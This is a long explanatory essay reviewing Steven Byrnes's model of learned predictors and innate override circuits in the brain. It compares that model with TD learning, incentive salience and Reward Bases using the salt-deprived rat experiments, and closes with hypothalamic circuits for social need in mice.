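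Byrnes finds a possible real-life example in a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who feared heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then suddenly felt calm, and he enjoyed climbing ladders afterwards. In the model, the context on the ladder stayed the same, so the fear assessor kept producing the same output until an innate circuit overrode the prolonged alarm and the assessor learned the new target, calm. The sudden change fits an override well, but this is a single anecdote, and many theories predict that fear will fade when no harm follows.

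### What the loop settles on

According to Byrnes, after enough experience each output approximates the average value of the next override, however far away that override is. While the loop is deferring, any constant output matches itself, so only the overrides determine which constant is right.

The enzymes a person makes now affect which override comes next, a complication that a commenter on the series pointed out. Someone who correctly expects no food for hours makes few enzymes, so they never trigger the override that stops production. The next override will then be the one that increases production at the next meal, although the output is low.

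Byrnes replied with an example in which every override is either 0 or 10. If an output of 2 leads to an override of 0 90% of the time, the average override is 1, so the output falls. At 1.8 the share of zeros is 85% and the average is 1.5, so the output falls further. At 1.7 the share is 83%, the average is also 1.7, and the output stops changing. The final output equals the average override, but it also helped cause that average. Byrnes conceded that "prediction" usually suggests a passive forecast of outside events, which this output is not.

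Another commenter suggested that the loop could oscillate without producing an error, because an output that repeats every 0.3 seconds also matches itself perfectly. Byrnes agreed that this would produce no error but argued that a predictor with a steady input has no reason to start oscillating. He says he has only worked through the algorithm in his head and hasn't simulated it. The toy circuit has so few parts that a simulation should be easy, and it could settle both questions for particular settings.

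### Fetching a sweater

Byrnes applies the same loop to valence. The person who thinks of the sweater spends perhaps thirty seconds on the stairs, still cold. Suppose the striatum predicts a valence of +5 during this time. The Steering Subsystem has no strong evidence either way, so it returns +5 as the actual valence, which keeps the plan active. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits for warmth and touch override that value. If the sweater has shrunk and the override is only +1, the striatum's prediction for the next trip falls to 5 + 0.5 × (1 − 5) = 3.

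Byrnes describes the "valence guess" and "actual valence" as his versions of value and reward, though not perfect matches. In the stairs example, the actual valence is only a copy of the guess, so it isn't ground truth, and he acknowledges that labeling it that way in his diagrams is a little misleading.

Each signal has its own mode, so the brain can override the goosebumps prediction while deferring to the valence prediction. Byrnes thinks real circuits probably take a weighted average of the two modes rather than switching completely between them.

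The Steering Subsystem can override the valence guess based on its own senses, as when someone stubs a toe, or based on other entries on the scorecard. For example, if the valence guess is negative but another assessor predicts salt and the body is short of it, the innate circuit can reject the guess. Most of the earlier models have no such step, because their reward function doesn't take a set of learned predictions as input.

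Campbell and colleagues' circuit result supports part of the valence loop. Dopamine neurons responded to changes in D1 activity, as they would if the loop compared the latest prediction with the previous one, which it must do in defer-to-predictor mode. However, Byrnes's toy circuit has no discounting, so a constant prediction should leave dopamine at baseline, whereas steady D1 activity in the mice pushed it below baseline. Byrnes omits discounting for simplicity and says the brain may use it.

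### The next override or the sum of future rewards

Textbook value is the sum of all future rewards, usually discounted, whereas Byrnes's value is the next override alone. If a cue leads to an override of +5 and then one of +3, its textbook value is 8 before discounting, and its value in Byrnes's sense is 5.

| Moment | Next override | Sum of future rewards, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| At the cue | 5 | 8 |
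| After the +5 | 3 | 3 |
| After the +3 | Depends on the next override | 0 |

The textbook version adds the reward to the prediction that follows it, so the target for the cue is 5 + 3 = 8. In Byrnes's circuit, the override replaces that prediction, so the target is 5 and the later +3 has no effect on the cue. If the second event were −3 instead, the textbook value of the cue would fall to 2, but Byrnes's would still be 5. The two versions agree if each episode has only one reward, such as a win or loss at the end of a game of Go.

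Byrnes prefers the next override mainly because a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad to him as one that hurts for 20. He connects this to the peak-end rule, the finding that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. If each second of pain counts as −1, the undiscounted sums are −40 and −20, while the next override is −1 in both cases.

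Discounting removes most of this difference. With γ at 0.9 per second, the sums are about −8.8 and −9.9. With the value of 0.56 that Masset and colleagues measured in dopamine neurons, both are about −2.3. The toe example is therefore evidence against an undiscounted sum, but it is little evidence against the discounted one that most models use. The peak-end rule also concerns how people remember an experience, which may differ from how their brains predicted it.

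Predicting only the next override seems unsuited to planning. Byrnes imagines a jelly bean that tastes good now but will cause a monster to bite off his arm tomorrow. The next override is the sweet taste, so eating the bean should have a positive value. He answers that he would think about tomorrow, and that this thought would make the plan seem bad. That may be true of a person who knows about the monster, but it relies on explicit foresight to account for the later harm, which the textbook value function includes by summing future rewards.

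An experiment in mice could test this. One odour would predict a single drop of water, and another would predict the same drop followed two seconds later by five more. If value reflects only the next override, the mouse should value both odours equally. A preference for the second odour would favour the view that value is a sum of future rewards, though Byrnes could reply that the mouse had thought past the first drop.

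Byrnes notes that each version can also imitate the other if the reward function can depend on value. In the example, a first override of 5 + 3 = 8 would give his circuit the textbook value at the cue, and a first reward of 5 − 3 = 2 would give the textbook algorithm a value of 5. So we can't tell the two versions apart from choices alone if we don't know the reward function. Byrnes expects that neither version is exactly right but that his own is closer, and he doesn't think the wider model depends on which version is right.

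### Where the assessors might be

Byrnes identifies most of the short-term predictors with medium spiny neurons, the class that includes the D1 and D2 neurons. These neurons occur throughout what he calls the extended striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, the lateral septum and part of the amygdala. They send their outputs to the pallidum, the substantia nigra and cell groups in the hypothalamus. Dopamine neurons bring back the supervisory signals, though he allows that the dopamine may carry the error instead of the correct answer.

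In Byrnes's account, most of the extended striatum works on the valence guess. Smaller areas in the amygdala, lateral septum and nucleus accumbens shell contain the assessors for bodily reactions such as freezing or cortisol release. He estimates that there are dozens to hundreds of assessors for these reactions, though elsewhere he suggests that the brain may have hundreds or thousands of assessors in all. He expects that the same small group of amygdala neurons controls goosebumps in everyone, but that the thoughts that activate it differ from person to person.

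He admits that he has no "super-solid evidence" for this arrangement. One study he cites found that two groups of amygdala neurons with different embryonic origins respond in different situations and connect to different targets. Another describes the outputs of the accumbens shell and part of the amygdala as scattered across many places, as he would expect if hundreds of cell groups each had their own target. A third identified five areas targeted by dopamine neurons that burst when something bad happens. He explains one of these areas, the tail of the striatum, differently, but argues that the other four contain assessors for bodily reactions, and that a mouse that freezes in terror should produce a positive error for freezing.

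None of these results shows a dopamine signal that trains one reaction and no other. The dopamine that Grove and colleagues found in the anterior basolateral amygdala comes closer, because it made mice learn about flavours without making them press a lever. But anatomists usually group the basolateral amygdala with the cortex rather than the striatum, so the finding supports the idea of separate supervisory signals better than Byrnes's map. A direct test would pair a tone with stimulation of the dopamine input to one proposed assessor. The tone should then trigger that assessor's reaction, but the animal shouldn't work to get the stimulation.

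Asterisk gives the example of fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each projecting to particular compartments of the mushroom body. Byrnes cites genomic evidence that the mushroom body and the mammalian forebrain share an evolutionary origin. If so, an array of small predictors with separate dopamine signals could be very old.

Byrnes has revised the anatomy repeatedly. In 2024 he deleted most of an earlier argument that the diversity of dopamine neurons supported his model, after Nathaniel Daw convinced him that the varied responses in Engelhard's maze had another explanation. He now says the feature-specific model by Daw, Witten and others (Lee et al., 2024) is probably the closest published match to his view of the valence system. Its features all share a single reward, so it supports the valence guess but not the separate assessors for bodily reactions.

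A reader of an early version also objected that the model seemed compatible with almost any dopamine response. Byrnes answered that the theory of a single error signal had led to a clearer prediction, which turned out to be wrong. That is a fair criticism of the old theory, but it doesn't make the new one easier to test.

### Learning inside the hypothalamus

If the hypothalamus doesn't learn from scratch, Byrnes has to explain why neurons there are important for learning. Sharpe, Marchant and colleagues (2017), in *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode Reward Predictions*, used light to inhibit GABA neurons in the lateral hypothalamus of rats. Inhibiting these neurons during training prevented the rats from learning about cues that predicted reward, and inhibiting them after training stopped a learned cue from motivating the rats. The neurons also sent signals of expected reward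 to the VTA, where these signals influenced further learning.

The same inhibition had the opposite effect on less important information. According to the review *The prediction-error hypothesis of schizophrenia*, it strengthened associations between neutral cues. It also abolished latent inhibition, the usual slowness to learn about a familiar cue that has never predicted anything. Hoang and Sharpe (2021) argue that the lateral hypothalamus biases learning towards cues close to reward. Sharpe (2023) criticises theories that treat the region as only a switch for feeding and describes it as an arbitrator of learning.

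Byrnes's model can accommodate much of this. In defer-to-predictor mode, a prediction travels from the striatum to the Steering Subsystem and back through dopamine neurons, so hypothalamic neurons on that route should carry learned predictions, and inhibiting them should disrupt learning. The experiments show that these neurons are necessary for learning, but not that they store the learned associations. The review also suggests that these GABA neurons may pass on information from other cells in the lateral hypothalamus.

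Byrnes also places the lateral habenula outside the Learning Subsystem, yet its responses change with learning. *Learning shapes the aversion and reward responses of lateral habenula neurons* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that a cue for something unpleasant came to excite habenula neurons in mice within a few trials. A cue for sucrose inhibited them only after prolonged training and with a high probability of reward. But the habenula could get these responses from the striatum, which does learn.

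A later experiment is harder for the model to explain. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2021), in *Past experience shapes the neural circuits recruited for future learning*, inhibited the GABA neurons while rats learned that a tone predicted a shock. Inhibition had no effect on how much inexperienced rats froze at the tone the next day. But in rats that had already learned about rewards, the neurons were necessary for learning about the shock. The comparison of inexperienced rats included only eight animals, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that experience can change the role of a hypothalamic circuit.

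Byrnes allows for some change in the Steering Subsystem. He distinguishes learning from scratch, which may adjust millions of connections, from circuits with one or a few adjustable settings. For example, a mouse that keeps winning fights becomes more aggressive, and a rat that repeatedly runs dangerously short of salt develops a greater baseline appetite for it. Byrnes guesses that the superior colliculus may need about eight adjustable numbers to keep its maps of sights and sounds aligned. Experience with reward might change a similar setting in the lateral hypothalamus, or it might change the input from the forebrain.

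These two explanations could account for almost any learned response in the hypothalamus. A more decisive experiment would block synaptic changes only in the lateral hypothalamus while leaving its neurons able to fire. If rats then couldn't learn separate meanings for many arbitrary cues, a few adjustable settings couldn't explain the result, and Byrnes would have to move the boundary between his two subsystems. Monkeys also have reward predictions in the lateral hypothalamus, but *Rewarding-unrewarding prediction signals under a bivalent context in the primate lateral hypothalamus* notes that little is known about how downstream neurons use them.

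### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

The scorecard solves a problem that exists only if the genome can't locate useful concepts in the cortex. Many researchers doubt that the cortex starts with so little innate knowledge. Byrnes lists the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum among his likely opponents. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of an AI model and think the cortex can already do useful things at birth. If the cortex contained even a few innate concepts, such as a face or another animal, innate circuits could connect to them directly and would need fewer Thought Assessors.

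Newborn behaviour should help to settle this, because Byrnes's hypothesis implies that any useful unlearned behaviour must come from the Steering Subsystem. He cites developmental researchers who hold that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face or limbs at birth. But the evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and music. A three-month-old has also had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, so its behaviour may not be innate.

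Byrnes also relies on the idea that all parts of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm. A uniform cortex could handle both vision and language if each area learned its function from its inputs, but it is hard to see how it could have innate knowledge specific to each. This argument is reasonable if one accepts that the cortex is uniform, but that is controversial.

Byrnes's most concrete argument concerns granule cells, neurons that mix their inputs in many combinations. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify each connection, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells. If the mixing is partly random, the circuits that receive the result must learn how to use it. This is good evidence that the cerebellum and parts of the cortex and hippocampus learn from scratch, but weaker evidence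 that the striatum and amygdala do, and Byrnes puts most of the assessors in those two regions. If the amygdala groups with different embryonic origins responded appropriately before any relevant experience, that would count against his claim about the amygdala.

Byrnes is confident mainly because he has assumed learning from scratch for years and keeps finding satisfying explanations. That is a reason to keep working with the assumption, but outsiders can't easily check how many other explanations he would have accepted. *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* describes the claim as still central to the revised series. The model could still hold if the claim were slightly wrong. Byrnes expects minor exceptions, and even a cortex with some innate concepts would need a way to connect learned concepts such as debt and sweaters to innate reactions.

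### The missing rules

Byrnes's model specifies the kinds of information that enter the Steering Subsystem and the kinds of signals that leave it, but gives much less detail about the calculation in between. He compares the innate rules to the part of a tax program that attaches a particular form for a particular state. His examples include getting goosebumps when cold and rewarding the cortex for getting food when undernourished. He doesn't specify how large the reward should be, how it depends on hunger, or how the brain weighs it against pain.

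The rule for digestive enzymes is the most explicit in the model, but Byrnes made it up as an illustration. For the hunger neurons of the hypothalamus, he lists real inputs and outputs but gives no equation connecting them. He has sketched longer accounts of laughter and other social reactions, also without equations. Anyone simulating the mouse at the spout would still have to choose a numerical value for water. The homeostatic theory, by contrast, gives an exact formula for reward but covers only the body's needs.

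Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk account, agrees that the model isn't fully worked out, either as biology or as an algorithm. He is sympathetic to it, having proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. He thinks that testing the details without a better map of the brain would mean searching without knowing where to look, and that the necessary mapping projects would take more than a few years to produce results. Byrnes thinks that understanding the innate drives should be the top priority of neuroscience and psychology.

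The AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed a similar division for machines in 2022. In his design, a fixed "intrinsic cost" measures the machine's immediate discomfort, and a trainable critic predicts future costs so the machine can choose actions that avoid them. The critic corresponds roughly to Byrnes's valence guess, and the intrinsic cost to the innate circuits that override it. But LeCun's intrinsic cost evaluates states represented by the machine's world model. If that representation is learned from scratch, the same problem arises as for a fixed circuit in the hypothalamus, and the design has no scorecard to translate the representation into a form the fixed cost can use. LeCun also leaves the designer to decide what should count as discomfort.

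## The salt experiment as a test of the models

Byrnes's favourite example of an innate rule overriding a learned value is a rat that suddenly needs salt. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013), 12 rats learned that when a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube in their mouths would deliver brine about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall, predicted sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

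After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the hormonal signals of severe sodium shortage. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day the levers appeared again, but nothing followed them. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats went straight to it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They behaved as before towards the other two levers, so the need for salt hadn't made them chew on everything.

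Later that day the salt followed the lever again, and the rats now licked their lips when they tasted it. These pairings didn't make the lever any more attractive than it had been before they tasted the salt that day. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong salt solution since the day of the test.

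The experiment used only twelve rats, but the change was large and appeared in essentially all of them. The result also fits older experiments in which rats short of sodium drank more of an almond or banana flavour that had once come with salt. What was new was that a cue could go from strongly repulsive to attractive. In separate rats, the lever and the sodium shortage together raised a marker of recent neural activity in the VTA by more than 450%, while the shortage alone had no significant effect there.

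### Why one stored value isn't enough

If the brine gives a reward of −1 and the learning rate is 0.1, TD learning gives the lever a value of almost exactly −1 after 50 pairings. Sodium depletion then changes the reward. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt normally pushed rats' VTA dopamine neurons below their baseline, but after sodium depletion it excited them more than sugar had. TD learning can use this new reward only when salt arrives, and none had arrived between the depletion and the first test trial. The lever's value is therefore still −1, and the rat should back away.

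Further trials without salt raise the value only towards 0, because each one goes better than expected. The value reaches about −0.35 after ten trials and can't become positive until the rat tastes salt and likes it.

Adding the body's sodium level to the state doesn't solve the problem either. *Reward Bases* points out that a TD learner would still need to experience the lever followed by rewarding salt several times while short of sodium. Until then, it either has no value for the lever in that state or generalises one from similar experiences, all of them bad.

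Even planning ahead may not be enough to explain the result. A rat that knows the lever leads to salt can recall how good salt was, but it remembers only disgust. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe this as a search tree with no leaf for "nice saltiness". They conclude that the rat must remember the taste itself, separately from how good it was, and evaluate that memory using its current bodily state.

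In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, a 2020 post that he has since replaced, Byrnes rejects the idea that the cortex could query the brain's real reward function to find out what salt would be worth now. The real function depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and large subcortical circuits, and he doesn't see how a brain could run all of that on an imagined event.

### Multiplying or shifting the value

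The psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that a learned cue motivates an animal through an interaction with its internal state. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he built on earlier work by Dalbir Bindra, who held that cues take on some of the motivating properties of the rewards they predict. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned the interaction into a formula. Incentive salience is their term for the pull that a cue exerts, and a factor κ (kappa) represents the state of the body:

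incentive salience = κr + γV(s′)

Here r is the learned reward, and κ is 1 if the body is in the same state as during training. Hunger might raise κ to 2 and double the pull of a food cue.

A multiplier of this kind can't explain the salt experiment. In the model κ is always positive, so if r is −1 and κ is 5, the result is −5 and the lever should repel the rat more than ever. A negative κ would reverse the sign, but it would also reverse the order of the outcomes. Three salt solutions worth −1, −2 and −3 would become worth 1, 2 and 3, so the most disgusting would become the best. Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and for cases where a value changes sign they add a term instead:

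incentive salience = r + log κ + γV(s′)

In the simulation, the value of a salt cue rises from −1.3 to about +0.3 when κ is 5, because log 5 is about 1.6. The values of all three solutions would rise by the same amount, so their order would not change. This isn't obviously right, since a rat short of sodium gets more of it from each mouthful of a stronger solution.

The shift also has to apply to the right cues. Adding 1.6 to everything would have made the third lever attractive, but the rats ignored it. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each appetite its own κ, which affects only the cues for that appetite's reward, and they list how to match κ to cues as an unsolved problem. This matching is a large part of what the model needs to explain. A lever with a stored value of −1 could predict salt, a shock or a bad smell, so the brain must also have stored that this lever predicts salt.

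Taken literally, the additive formula has a stranger consequence, that the rat should prefer the less reliable of two levers. A lever that brings salt one time in ten would have a learned value of about −0.1, which the shift would raise to 1.5, while a lever that always brings salt would reach only 0.6. The modellers could avoid this by shifting the value of the salt itself and then multiplying by the chance of getting it, but that requires a prediction of salt that is separate from its value.

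### One value for each kind of reward

In *Reward Bases*, Beren Millidge and colleagues build in exactly that kind of prediction. They split reward into types, such as food, water and salt, and give each type i a weight m_i for how much the animal currently needs it:

r = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …

Each type also has its own learned value, V_i, which ordinary TD learning trains with r_i as the reward. The animal combines these values only when it evaluates a situation:

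V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

The total is the same as in ordinary TD learning if the weights never change, but when they change, the total changes at once, with no new learning. In the simulation of the salt experiment, the weight for sugar is always 1, and the weight for salt is −1 during training and +0.5 during the shortage.

| Lever | Learned salt value | Learned sugar value | Total in normal state | Total when short of salt |
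|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This reproduces the reversal at the salt lever and the lack of change at the other two. However, the modellers chose +0.5 because it matched the rats' behaviour, so the simulation doesn't test whether the brain arrives at such a weight. The negative weight also makes the saltiest solution go from worst to best, which Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

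The predictive map described earlier could do the same calculation, but it stores an entry for every pair of states. The two models performed about equally well in a simulated room with 36 locations and three kinds of reward, but the map needed 1,296 numbers and Reward Bases needed 108. The tradeoff is that Reward Bases can adapt only to changes in reward types it already tracks.

The model implies that dopamine neurons should differ in which reward they respond to. Millidge and colleagues tested this on older recordings of 19 dopamine neurons, made while one monkey saw cues for different amounts of juice or banana. The responses of seven neurons depended on the type of reward, and none of 1,000 random shuffles of the data produced that many. Across neurons, the responses to the largest juice and the largest banana portion were uncorrelated, although these were the monkey's two favourite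 rewards. Two neurons fired less after the cue for the large banana portion.

Most of the neurons responded to a mixture of the two types, so the simplest version of the model, with separate neurons for each reward, doesn't fit the data. Millidge and colleagues showed in a simulation that a network can learn the right values from mixed errors too, using the same feedback alignment as Wärnberg and Kumar's model. The evidence is still limited, and it conflicts with the overlapping responses to food and water tones that Mamaligas and colleagues found in mice.

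A second comparison used dopamine measurements from rats that could press one lever for food and another for sucrose. After the rats had eaten their fill of one reward, dopamine rose less at the lever for that reward, even on the first trial. The model can explain this with two weights fitted to eight data points, but a single stored value for each lever can't. However, unlike the rats in the salt experiment, these rats had just tasted the reward while becoming full, so they had a chance to learn that it was no longer so good.

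### An innate rule about expected salt

Byrnes gives his current account in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, published in 2024 and updated in January 2026. During training, one Thought Assessor learns that the lever predicts the taste of salt, and the valence assessor learns that the lever is bad. When the rat becomes short of sodium, these predictions stay the same, but the Steering Subsystem responds differently because it has an innate rule that expected salt is good if the body lacks it. It overrides the valence assessor's negative guess with positive valence, and the rat approaches the lever.

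Byrnes's model is close to Reward Bases, with the salt assessor corresponding to the salt value and the innate rule to the weight. But Byrnes's model also has a general valence guess, which can disagree with the salt prediction, and its innate rule can take any form. Reward Bases has only the separate values, which it multiplies by their weights and adds.

Byrnes's 2020 version of the rule at first rewarded the rat for imagining salt, which commenters pointed out made little sense. He changed the rule so that reward followed increases in the expectation of salt. The rat would then gain reward by turning the idea of salt into a definite plan and lose reward by dropping the idea, much as a TD error follows changes in value.

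Byrnes also uses salt to criticise PVLV. In that model, the amygdala learns from a single dopamine signal, and different dopamine receptors fix in advance whether a reaction is associated with good or bad events. But whether salivating in anticipation of salt is a good or bad sign depends on whether the rat lacks salt or has had too much. Byrnes therefore thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem must process the amygdala's output before it affects dopamine neurons.

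Mollick replied that in PVLV, information about the body can travel from the hypothalamus to the ventral striatum through the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in valuation. Byrnes suspects that the learning would still go wrong, though he says he may be missing something. The reply also doesn't explain how rats behave in their first salt shortage, because this route delivers the sodium level to circuits that learn, and a rat that has never been short of salt has had no chance to learn what a low level means.

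Byrnes isn't certain that his explanation of this experiment is right. The rats may have been slightly short of salt now and then, and some of their food may have tasted slightly salty. The valence assessor could then have learned from ordinary meals that salt is good when the body lacks it, and no innate rule about expected salt would be needed. He considers this less likely but worth checking.

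### When animals have to taste first

Other experiments seem to show the opposite of the salt result. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. But rats that had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before the training, in sessions without a lever or chain, strongly preferred the lever. Psychologists call this incentive learning, because the animal has to learn from experience how good an outcome is in a given bodily state.

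The same thing happens when a need shrinks. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed that making rats less hungry did not detectably change how much they pressed a lever that no longer delivered pellets, unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. Pure habit can't explain this, because a habit wouldn't depend on whether the rats had eaten that meal.

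This is a serious problem for Reward Bases. The rats learned about the lever while hungry, so its food value should be about 1. If a full stomach lowers the weight for food from 1 to 0.2, the lever's total value should fall to 0.2 immediately, whether or not the rat has eaten pellets while full. Letting needs also scale the learning rate doesn't help, because hungry rats would still have learned the food value fully. Millidge and colleagues accept that other systems in the brain also guide choices, so they could argue that one of those controls how the rats respond to the lever, but they would then need a rule for when that system takes over.

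Berridge and colleagues distinguish cues from actions. The lever in the salt experiment was only a signal, whereas the rats in the incentive learning experiments had to choose an action. Robinson and Berridge argue that such decisions rely mainly on memories of how good the outcome was.

Byrnes thinks the delay matters more. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the brine came as it withdrew, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press the lever, walk to the food or water and open a flap. Byrnes proposes that predictions of particular bodily events, such as tasting salt, extend only a few seconds or steps ahead, while the valence guess extends much further. On this account, only the valence guess is active when Dickinson and Balleine's rats are at the lever, and it has to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when the rat is thirsty.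 Closer to the drink, the specific prediction becomes active and innate circuits can respond to it.

The best support for this comes from flap opening in Balleine's 1992 study. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full still pressed the lever eagerly but rarely opened the flap to the food. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Opening a flap is an action too, so a distinction between cues and actions wrongly groups it with lever pressing. The smell of food behind the flap might have contributed to this result, but a 1995 study examined timing more directly and found that incentive learning mattered less for nearly immediate consequences than for distant ones.

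Dickinson had a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he set off happily to find more watermelon, and felt sick only when he got close to the stalls. Byrnes has since conceded that this example makes his account look too simple. After gagging on the fruit, a person may feel queasy just thinking about it, so some bodily predictions must extend more than a few seconds ahead, at least in humans.

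In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas, rats short of sodium immediately pressed a lever more, although the salt water was some steps away. This seems to contradict the delay account. But in Byrnes's simplified description, the rats pressed equally often whether the lever had produced salt water or plain water, and they pressed more if they had tasted more salt in that cage. He suggests that the cage had become a cue for salt, which made the rats eager to do something, and the lever was the obvious thing to try.

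A rat's relevant past experience is also hard to rule out. When other researchers repeated the thirst experiment with more dilute sugar water, the rats adjusted at once. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that dilute sugar water tastes like plain water, which every rat has drunk when thirsty. An evaluation that seems innate may therefore come from earlier learning about something similar.

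### Where the weight comes from

All three repairs need a signal of how much sodium the body lacks. Zhang and colleagues set κ by hand. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that they "simply assumed" the weights are known, and suggest that the hypothalamus might calculate each one as the setpoint minus the current level. That would give the right sign during a shortage. But a rat with exactly the right amount of sodium would have a weight of 0, so it should be indifferent to strong brine, whereas the rats found it disgusting. The drive formula handles this case better, because a large dose takes a balanced rat past its setpoint. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* also makes the usefulness of salt depend on the body's state.

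Byrnes gives no equation for his salt rule or his other innate rules. Some of the sensors that detect a salt shortage are known. Robinson and Berridge note that the hormone aldosterone, which rises during a shortage, acts on neurons in the nucleus of the solitary tract and the amygdala, and that angiotensin II acts on the subfornical organ. No one has shown where these signals combine with a learned prediction of salt.

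### An experiment to separate the models

A version of the salt experiment with three levers could distinguish between the models. The first lever would always bring brine immediately, as in the original. The second would also bring it immediately, but only one time in ten. The third would always bring brine, but after a ten-second delay containing a distraction. The table shows the value each model gives the levers when they first appear during a salt shortage, using a discount rate of 0.9 per second and the numbers from the earlier examples.

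| Lever | Value before the shortage | Additive state factor | Reward Bases | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always, at once | −1 | +0.6 | +0.5 | Positive |
| One time in ten, at once | −0.1 | +1.5 | +0.05 | Probably weakly positive |
| Always, after a gap | −0.35 | −0.35 | +0.17 | Still negative |

The state factor acts only on the reward immediately ahead, so it leaves the third lever unchanged. Responses to the second lever can therefore distinguish that model from the other two, and responses to the third can distinguish Reward Bases from Byrnes's account. If the rats avoided the third lever before the shortage and kept avoiding it afterwards, a steeper discount rate couldn't reconcile Reward Bases with that result. In that model, the avoidance and the later attraction both come from the same learned salt value, so anything that removed the attraction would have removed the avoidance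 too.

The same experiment could include an action that delivers salt straight into the mouth. Rats wouldn't work for strong brine during training, but thirsty rats will drink a weak solution. If delay explains the difference, rats short of sodium should perform this action more from the first trial. If the distinction between cues and actions explains it, they should do so only after tasting the salt in that state.

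## Social rewards and other triggers that must first be learned

A rat can sense salt with its tongue and a salt shortage through its hormones, and sugar has a receptor too, but no receptor detects a friend's approval. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks he is stupid. The remark stings because of its meaning. Only his learned world model represents that meaning, as with the idea of debt, so the genome can't have wired either one to an innate reaction. To learn the connection, the brain needs a signal that marks when an insult has happened, and some circuit has to produce that signal.

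Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. He accepts that one could avoid it by denying that the cortex learns from scratch, though he doesn't do so. The best measurements of social reward come from mice and songbirds, and some of these animals' social rewards depend less on learned concepts than one might expect.

### Company as a bodily need

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice from the siblings they lived with and later reunited them for ten minutes. The longer the mice had been alone, up to five days, the more they interacted. An hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days alone.

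Researchers in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard imaged neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. Some, the isolation neurons, were active while a mouse was alone and went quiet when a companion returned, while others did the reverse. Mice with more active isolation neurons interacted more at the reunion.

Exciting the isolation neurons with light made mice seek company even when they already lived in a group. Exciting them before a reunion made mice interact more afterwards, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. Mice avoided a chamber where they received this stimulation, so the stimulation was probably unpleasant. Inhibiting the same neurons made isolated mice less sociable.

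Exciting the reunion neurons also made isolated mice less sociable, as if they had already had company, and mice preferred the chamber where these neurons were excited. Inhibiting the neurons did not prolong the interaction, though it should have if they signal satiety. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have inhibited too few neurons, or that other cells also signal satiety.

The discomfort of isolation and the urge to end it may depend on different connections. Stimulating the isolation neurons' connections to the lateral habenula, which can silence dopamine neurons, made mice avoid the place where they received it but didn't make them more sociable. Exciting oxytocin neurons elsewhere in the hypothalamus during isolation increased later social interaction, and inhibiting them reduced it.

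The reunion neurons' link to dopamine is less certain. They connect densely to the VTA, and dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose when the siblings met again. A drug that prolongs dopamine's action there made the siblings interact more. But the group didn't test whether the neurons cause the dopamine release, and concluded only that they presumably contribute to it.

Mice detect company largely by touch. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider, but not touch them, interacted about as much at the reunion as mice that had been alone. A drug that dulls touch slowed the return to normal. After a day alone, mice preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and 30 trips through the cloth tunnel made them less sociable. The cloth inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons and excited about 35% of the reunion neurons. An innate circuit could get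 this information from the skin without a learned concept of a companion.

However, touch may not explain everything. The neurons responded differently when the mice rejoined their siblings than when they met an unfamiliar female, whose fur is presumably just as soft. This may be because the mice touched the stranger less, but recognising a sibling may also matter, and that probably involves learning. Isolated mice of a second, less sociable strain showed no preference for the cloth.

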